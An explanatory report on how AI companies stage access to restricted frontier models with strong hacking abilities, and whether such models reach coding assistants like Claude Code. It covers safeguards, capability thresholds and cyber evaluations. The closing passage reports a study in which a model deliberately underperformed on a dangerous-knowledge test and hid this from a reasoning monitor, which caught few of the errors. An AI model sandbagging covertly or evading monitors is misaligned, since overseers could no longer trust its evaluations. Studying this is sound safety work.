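# Whether restricted frontier models reach general coding assistants, and what staged access means for safety decisions

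## Restricted models, coding assistants and the stages of access

Staged access means opening an AI model to successively wider groups of users, with a decision before each step. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since April 2026, AI companies have staged access to some of their frontier models because those models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous if misused. A restricted model is one that its developer offers only to organisations it has selected or vetted. General release makes a model available to any paying or registered user, with whatever safeguards the developer keeps in place. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit misuse.

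The restricted models are also very good at programming, and many programmers now work with a coding assistant, a product in which a model reads, writes and runs code for its user. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Programmers therefore want to know whether a restricted model will ever be available in the assistant they use, and the companies have to decide what would make that safe.

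The question arose on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted its users to have models of that class at scale, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

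Programmers had reason to be interested in the model, because AWS's catalogue page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists autonomous coding and long-running agents among its purposes, alongside cybersecurity. Within a day of the news, Austin's *Project Glasswing + Claude Mythos* explained what it meant for people who use Claude Code daily. Dora, writing on a software vendor's blog, had heard from three people in one week who assumed that Anthropic had a form for requesting access. Dora searched for forty minutes and found only a line in the documentation saying that access was by invitation. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, called the restriction bad news for everyone who was not a trusted partner, but accepted it because he found the security risks credible. Mythos Preview stayed restricted, but Fortune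 (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, went on general release with safeguards on 9 June.

### Why a good programmer is also a good attacker

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding assistant runs the model in a loop. The user states a task, such as fixing a login page that fails for new customers, and the model responds with a request to open a file or run a command. The assistant's software carries out the request on the user's machine and returns the result as text, and the model picks its next action. The loop can run for hours without the user watching before the model reports that it has finished.

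Anthropic's security researchers used this same arrangement to look for vulnerabilities, flaws through which an outsider can make a program misbehave. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and entered a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging output when it needed more information. It then either reported that it had found nothing or described a flaw and provided an exploit, a working method of abusing it. The model would follow much the same steps if a programmer asked for the cause of a crash. Mythos Preview was therefore running inside a coding assistant before Anthropic announced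 it, so compatibility with the product was not the obstacle to offering it there.

One of the flaws the team found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can report which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far off (about 2^31 positions) that the arithmetic overflowed, two contradictory conditions both came out true, and the machine crashed. Willison looked up the fix and found that it added one condition, which discards reports that start too far back. Someone who knows about the missing check can use that knowledge to fix the program or to crash machines that run it.

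This is called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or action serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The ability grew quickly. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when the team repeated the experiment. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also saw a step up in separate tests of multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, in which testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. If Carlini and colleagues are right about the cause, a developer cannot avoid the dangerous skill simply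 by not teaching it, and has to decide who gets the model and what the model will do for them.

### The stages

Several arrangements lie between a model that nobody outside the company has touched and a file that anyone can copy.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | Whether it can undo the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff | All use, if it keeps records | Yes |
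| Selected partners | Organisations it invites | Requests and answers, within the contract's data terms | Yes, by closing access |
| Vetted applicants | Organisations that apply and pass a check | The same, plus what applicants disclose about themselves | Yes, for one user or for all |
| General release with safeguards | Any paying or registered user | Requests and answers, but seldom who is really asking or why | Yes, while the model runs only on servers under its control |
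| General release without safeguards | The same | The same, if it looks | Yes, on the same condition |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing after the download | No |

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model for its own work before or without release, already carries some risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, dates the first internal use to 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before that use, Anthropic held the model back for a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. Because only employees would be using the model, the concern was its own conduct more than misuse.

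A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic gave selected partners a model whose classifiers ran without blocking anything, because defenders have to do things that look like attacks. The classifiers monitored three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent use and great potential for harm, such as developing an exploit; and those that are mostly innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities. In a general release, Anthropic planned to block requests for worms outright and exploit development in many or most cases. As access widens, the developer knows less about each user and has to rely more on safeguards.

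Developers' safety policies often contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The Mythos Preview system card states that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's policy, so the company was free to decide otherwise.

Vetted applicants seek access themselves through a verification programme, in which organisations apply for capabilities that are blocked for ordinary users. Anthropic's programme for security teams has had three tiers of access since 6 October 2026. Observation has gaps even for these applicants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page of a later restricted model, the company keeps data from these models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but eligible customers who already had a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for now.

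General release with safeguards is the stage that matters most for coding assistants. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it hands the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. This is called fallback. At launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback at under 5% on average and acknowledged that some of the blocked requests would be harmless. The worst failure for such a system is a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests, because one person who finds it can share it with everyone. Before general release, a developer should have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

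A single model can be at two stages of access at once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public uses it with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas, while vetted organisations use a version that performs better in those areas.

A developer can also put a model on general release without safeguards. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a June update, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but a restriction at one company still protects the public only until another company openly offers the same ability. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, goes further because anyone with the file can run the model, copy it, or retrain it until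 its built-in restraints are gone.

The last column of the table has a limit, because closing an account stops future use but the former user keeps everything the model has already produced, including any working exploits.

### From files to services

OpenAI gave staged release its first prominent trial in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) recount in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and published the version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Laboratories then published language models as files, and OpenAI could not take back a copy once someone had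 downloaded it. It could therefore stage only the strength of the model, and it used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about the larger ones. Meanwhile, it shared GPT-2 under agreements with four research organisations, which studied misuse, detection and bias.

OpenAI watched the forums where misuse of GPT-2 might be planned and found some discussion but no significant action. It admitted that this method would miss skilled criminal groups and states. It also found that withholding the model could not work for long, because students at two universities had replicated it independently and one group had published its version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, therefore described the episode as an attempt to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. The report proposed that a neutral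 "staged release board" choose who gets early access, since testers picked by the developer may appear to risk losing their place if they publish unflattering results.

By then OpenAI had stopped releasing model files and offered GPT-3, the successor model, through an interface on its own servers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, built a general theory on that example. He argues that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can lend out the tool while keeping the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Withholding part of the information works badly for dual-use technology, because no partial release limits recipients to beneficial uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, for fear of offensive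 answers. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they could use the full model.

Structured access, in Shevlane's sense, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or rebuilding it without the use controls. Both sets are far easier to maintain on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests, block users who break the rules and remove a capability that turns out to be harmful.

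*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Towards the open end, outside research becomes easier and misuse becomes harder to control. Solaiman is sceptical about restricting access to anything downloadable. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Even the operator of a hosted service cannot tell whether an approved user has lent a colleague the password. Solaiman also warns that whoever controls access has the power to decide who benefits.

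Most of the stages in the table above would fall within one or two of Solaiman's levels. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic kept the weights to itself and varied who could send requests and which requests it would answer. A developer can do this only if it offers the model as a service. OpenAI in 2019 had to be right before it published each set of weights. A company that runs a service can open it to a few users, watch what they do, and close it again if the evidence is bad. It can therefore act on weaker evidence, provided that it actually watches and that the harm is slow enough to catch.

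The same control lets governments cut off access to a model, which they could not have done with GPT-2 once people had downloaded its weights. In 2026 the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted model released alongside it. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

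### Safety or shortage

A company may also admit users gradually because it lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone. In a May column, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, Lee (2026) reported that sceptics suspected this motive behind the limits on Mythos Preview, while Anthropic said its reasons were purely about safety. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, had argued about the motive from the start. One thought Anthropic might be unable to run the model at a profit, but conceded that it could have charged more.

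Access staged because computing capacity is limited should look different from access staged for safety. A capacity shortage affects all requests regardless of subject, and a company can relieve it with higher prices, usage limits or new data centres. Safety risks depend on who is using the model and what they ask it to do, and they last until safeguards or defenders are ready. The terms for Mythos Preview fit the safety explanation fairly well, because Anthropic chose partners based on the software they maintain and restricted them to cybersecurity work. But a company short of capacity would also have had reason to keep the list of partners short, and outsiders cannot see how much capacity Anthropic had to spare, so both motives may have played a part.

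With Fable 5, safety limits are easier to separate from capacity limits. The fallback to a weaker model applied to dangerous subjects, and better safeguards could narrow it. Anthropic also planned to move Fable 5 from its standard subscriptions to pay-as-you-go pricing, and Gizmodo quoted the company as aiming to restore it "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so". That change would affect a programmer building a website as much as someone probing a network, and no safety case would have reversed it.

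## What counts as a restricted model reaching a coding assistant

People who ask whether a restricted model will reach a coding assistant may mean any of four things:

- The same trained model arrives, with the weights that selected partners already use.
- An equally capable model arrives, whatever its name.
- The model arrives with all its abilities usable, so that a subscriber can do whatever a partner can do.
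- A product uses the model for one fixed task, such as scanning code for flaws, and passes the results to the customer.

Which meaning matters depends on the user. A programmer rewriting a large website can use any equally capable model. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems and report the weak points, needs the abilities that safeguards block. A hospital's security team may want only a list of flaws in its own software. Anthropic's releases between April and November 2026 met the needs of some of these users but not others.

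### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April, Anthropic ruled out general release for Mythos Preview, but not for other models of its class. In the passage that Willison quoted that day, the company said it would next launch new safeguards with an upcoming model from its ordinary Opus line and refine them there, where mistakes would do less harm. *Claude Security is now in public beta*, also from Anthropic, describes such safeguards in Claude Opus 4.7, which automatically detected and blocked requests that suggested high-risk security work. A careful reader could therefore expect other models of this class to be released generally, even if Mythos Preview was not.

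In May, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic prepares Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security* reported that some users had briefly seen "Mythos 1" in the interface, and that a new line in the source code read "Access to the Claude Mythos model in Claude Code and Claude Security." This was good evidence that Anthropic was preparing to connect the model to both products, but weak evidence about who would get it, because the company would need the same text whether it was giving access to a few invited partners or to all subscribers. No model called Mythos 1 followed. The announcements listed on Anthropic's Mythos page go from Preview to Mythos 5.

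On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards that general release would need, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough for general release. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic had also wanted the safeguards to be precise. It had written on 2 June that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge, and at the launch it conceded that Fable 5's were stricter than ideal. It seems to have accepted strong but imprecise safeguards for the release and put off making them more precise.

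The launch came 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for the partners who had been using Mythos Preview. It described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price. The public therefore got a model as capable as Mythos Preview for most purposes, but never Mythos Preview itself, so Anthropic's April statement remained true.

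The answer about the weights is different for Mythos 5, because partners and the public received the same trained model on the same day. Outsiders cannot compare the weights, so they have only Anthropic's word that the model is the same, and the claim also helps to sell Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* repeated the claim and noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

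### In Claude Code

Anthropic's launch post offered Fable 5 "everywhere" from 9 June. Anthropic's help page *Claude Fable models on your plan* lists Claude Code among the products where subscribers can use the model, if they have version 2.1.170 or later. The page gives no date for that version, but MCP Directory's guide for programmers, *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, attributes launch-day complaints about a missing Fable 5 to older versions whose menu did not show it. Programmers who updated could evidently select the model on the day of its release.

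According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the Claude Code documentation, no plan uses a Fable model by default, so users have to select one by typing a short command or picking Fable from a menu. People on the free plan can't use it, and the menu entry may be greyed out for organisations whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Many Claude Code users may never have worked with the model.

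Anthropic has repeated the paired release twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the September pair, and Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reported the November pair.

| Date in 2026 | For selected or vetted organisations | For any paying user |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | No model of this class |
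| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

The abilities of a restricted model also reach coding assistants through ordinary progress, as newer general models catch up. By November, Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming ability, Anthropic reports scores of 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 32.4% for Fable 5.1. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 5.5 also beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two security tests, by 67.6% to 61.7% and by 81.3% to 78.3%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products. If the scores are right, any subscriber could select a model that would, without its safeguards, be better at security work than one Anthropic still reserved for vetted organisations. By then the company was restricting the use of certain abilities more than access to a particular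 model.

### The abilities that stayed behind

Anthropic's scores for version 5.2 give a rough idea of what the public version lacks. On most tests, the company reports a single score for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and it adds a separate Mythos score where Fable's safeguards interfered. The two models share a single score on each of the two coding tests. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. On the tests of cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic reports only the Mythos result.

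On these figures, a programmer with an ordinary task loses nothing by using the public version, but a security specialist loses most of what made the restricted model interesting. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the fallback in Fable 5.2 covers penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. A programmer who writes software for a genetics laboratory may therefore get less of the model than one who builds online shops, even though both selected Fable.

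Some abilities are weaker in both versions. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic limited the model's gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. These limits also apply to the version vetted organisations use, so lifting the safeguards would not remove them. Anthropic says the change did not affect the model's ability to work as a coding agent.

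Since 6 October, some individuals have been able to use more of the model's security abilities. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, independent researchers, maintainers of open-source software and people who hunt bugs for rewards can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, with an ordinary Pro subscription. Every tier includes Mythos models. Anthropic's instructions address users of Claude Code among others, so a successful applicant can presumably run a Mythos model there. Defense Access covers malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. It does not cover developing exploits, which Anthropic permits only for approved organisations. Even at the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it is unusable. The public therefore cannot use all the model's abilities, and vetted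 individuals can use only some of those that the public version blocks.

### Claude Security

Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic offers it to customers of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, and at first ran it on generally available Opus models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that scans could run on Mythos 5. The scans have since moved to Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security notes that Enterprise customers can use them without belonging to the Cyber Verification Program. An organisation that has never applied for vetting can therefore have a restricted model scan its code.

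An administrator turns the product on, and a user chooses a repository, which holds a program's code and its history. The user never writes a prompt. The model reads the code and returns a list of findings, each with a category from a standard catalogue of weaknesses, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. To apply the fix, the user can open Claude Code on the web, which runs on the models the organisation already has there. A person must approve every patch. If the organisation uses Fable 5.2 for the repair, the same trained model finds the flaw and helps fix it, but under different rules for each task.

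Anthropic argues that the riskiest situation is one in which a user has direct access to the model and can steer it towards harm. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its verification programme for other firms that want to build on its models. It accepts applications for "constrained" products, whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept them for products whose customers can prompt the model, a category that includes coding assistants. Under this classification, a scan in Claude Security differs from access to Mythos in a coding assistant.

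The argument is stronger for what customers can ask than for what they can learn. Customers can learn where a program is weak from a finding or from a suggested fix, such as the one condition added in OpenBSD. That knowledge is fairly harmless if only the customer runs the program. But most companies build on open-source components that many others also use, so a flaw in one of those components affects the others' systems too. A dishonest customer could take the finding to another model or a human expert to get an exploit written.

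Anthropic says the service is for scanning code the customer owns. Enterprise customers have contracts and billing records, which make abuse easier to trace and should deter many people who would misuse an anonymous account. Some risk remains, and Anthropic claims only that it is "much lower" when users receive specific outputs.

Whether this counts as access depends on what the customer wanted. A programmer cannot ask Claude Security to design a database or explain an error, so it does not provide access for general coding. A security team does get the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the model, and the gain may be large. Help Net Security, citing Anthropic, reports an unnamed security firm's claim that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Fable 5.2 lets users do open-ended work with the model but blocks most of its security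 skill. Claude Security provides some of that skill but does not allow open-ended work. It is probably most accurate to say that the restricted model's findings reach Claude Code but the model itself does not.

### A rollout set by capacity

Subscribers also faced limits unrelated to hacking, because Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be very high and hard to predict. Customers who paid by usage, through the API or a consumption-based Enterprise plan, had full access from the first day. Anthropic planned to give flat-rate subscribers access in stages. It included Fable 5 in the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans from 9 to 22 June. From 23 June, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use the model, unless Anthropic had enough capacity to extend the included period.

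The US government's order suspended the model from 12 June to 1 July, and the move to credits took place in July instead. Until 19 July, a promotion let subscribers spend up to half their weekly usage limit on Fable 5. After that, Max subscribers and holders of premium seats kept an allowance of the same size, while Pro subscribers and holders of standard seats paid with credits. Goel reported that Anthropic extended the allowance to Pro plans and standard Team seats when version 5.2 came out in November. Anthropic also cut the price from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

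Only billing changed for Pro subscribers between 19 and 20 July, but price limits and safety limits can look alike in Claude Code. For some subscribers, the menu marks Fable with "Requires usage credits", which is a price limit. If an organisation does not let Anthropic retain its data, the menu may grey Fable out. That is a safety limit, because Anthropic monitors retained data for misuse.

### Why forecasts about "the model" were ambiguous

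Suppose someone predicted in April that "the model" would be in Claude Code by the end of July. The prediction was right if it meant an equally capable model, but wrong if it meant the weights of Mythos Preview or a model with all of Mythos Preview's abilities usable. If a product that used the model for one fixed task also counted, even outside Claude Code, the prediction missed by three weeks.

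Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, had to define in writing what counted as a release. Polymarket's question, as recorded in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos released by…?*, required the public release of a model named Claude Mythos, or of a model confirmed to be the one revealed by a data leak on 26 March. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that the rival market Kalshi would pay if Anthropic released "a model called Mythos" to the public. A release through an expensive subscription would count, but a closed test would not. Neither market's wording covered an equally capable successor with another name.

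On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. According to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, an automated market analysis, the implied chance of a public Mythos before 1 August fell from 92% to 10% that day. Traders who had correctly predicted when the public would get a model of this class lost money because it was not called Mythos. Some were understandably annoyed and complained that the distinction was semantic, but the contract had never mentioned capability.

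Later market questions covered the class instead. Polymarket Explorer shows a later question that any model Anthropic officially described as Mythos-class could satisfy, and models branded either Mythos or Fable could satisfy a second Kalshi question. When Anthropic announced version 5.1 on 1 September, Kalshi's newer question paid out because anyone with a Pro subscription could use Fable 5.1. The older question stayed open because Mythos 5.1 went only to approved organisations. Hari put the chance of a public model called Mythos by the end of the year at between 15% and 24%. In November, Mythos 5.2 also went only to vetted organisations.

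The expanded verification programme makes even "public" harder to define. Polymarket's rules counted an open waiting list as public access but excluded any form of private access. Under Defense Access, any bug hunter with a paid plan can submit an identity document, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days but may refuse. A forecast about the next restricted model would be easier to settle if it predicted whether an unvetted subscriber could get the model to do a specific task, such as producing a working exploit for a known flaw.

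## The capability thresholds that lead to restriction

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, but the largest AI companies also have written policies for dangerous models. Such a policy names a danger, defines the level of ability at which a model would create it, sets tests for that ability, and lists the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches that level. With such a policy, a company can set its limits before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

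### From a test score to a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability if someone could plausibly use it to cause new harm on that scale, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company can measure the ability. The three tracked areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (using AI to speed up AI research).

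Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes known kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to severe harm.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could get out of the model if the safeguards failed. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a slower investigation, for example by outside experts.

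The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much interpretation it takes to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On a set of 322 virology questions, the model scored 55.78%, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. The threshold on a test of practical laboratory knowledge was 80%. Astra scored 63.33% before OpenAI adjusted for the many questions it had refused, and 90% afterward, because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model. With this adjustment, Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution.

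### High and Critical in cybersecurity

A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems set up to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

The Critical level also has two conditions, and meeting either is enough. The first is that the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the program's maintainers do not yet know about. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

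When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft. It also needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company, and against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal deployment. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025 it had not yet defined these safeguards, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

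The test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can support this with any of three claims about misuse:

- Users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model.
- Monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much harm.
- The people who have access are trustworthy.

Restricting a model is one way to make the claim about trustworthy users, and OpenAI lists release to gradually wider groups among the possible safeguards. A company that can make one of the other claims does not have to restrict the model.

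The framework gives no figure for how often a safeguard has to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says the level of assurance required is very unclear. It also calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says a model might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. But the critique is fairly relaxed about misuse when the developer hosts the model, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model. This assumes that someone notices the small attacks and traces them to the model, which is harder if the attacker used the model only to write an exploit and ran it elsewhere.

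The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

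Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, introduced the current layout. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under version 3.0 the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But a company's view of its rivals is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and if several companies reason this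 way, they could all continue development.

The policy now relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and how it is handling them. According to Anthropic's version history, since version 3.2 of 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic still made Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. It was no longer certain that blocking only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, as it had done before, was enough.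 In one test, Mythos 5 did better than specialised models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. This skill is useful for designing gene therapies but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore restricted biology more than its judgement about CB-2 might suggest. It had taken a similar step in April with hacking, which neither CB level covers.

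Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. In the September 2025 version, one of these levels concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks. When a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case and reviews it before an external launch.

| Policy | Relevant thresholds | Main requirements | Left to the company's judgement |
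|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical in cybersecurity | High: safeguards against misuse before outside release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until a standard exists | Whether a model has crossed the level, and how much protection is enough |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CB-1 and CB-2, for chemical and biological weapons | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Whether to restrict a model that is dangerous mainly for its hacking ability |
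| Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels, including one for cyberattacks | A safety case, reviewed before an external launch | Whether the safety case is good enough |

### Measuring the ability to attack

The simplest common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. After that jump, OpenAI planned as though each new model might reach the High threshold.

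The UK's AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network because a real intruder has to string many successes together, which a self-contained capture-the-flag puzzle doesn't test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of the model (a version saved further into training) did so in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

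Completing even 3 out of 10 attempts requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96% of the time to complete 30% of its attempts, because 0.963 to the 32nd power is about 0.3. To complete 60%, it would need about 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry a failed step, so these figures are rough. They suggest that a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks.

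Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and with 6 in 10, from about 31% to 83%. The later checkpoint was probably better, but these results alone are not enough to establish that.

The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real attacks difficult. No security team is watching the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, an intruder who set off alarms might lose access at the fifth of the 32 steps. The result is good evidence that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network on its own, but weaker evidence that it could attack a bank with security staff on duty all night.

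Developers have also made different access decisions for models with the same score. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each finished 3 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as an ordinary product with safeguards.

Some tests can no longer measure the full ability of newer models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. While solving it, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, so the second test did not measure the upper end of its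 ability either.

Both OpenAI's framework and its system card treat the results of such tests as a lower bound on a model's ability, because the same model might do better with a better prompt or better tools. A model might also score low on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

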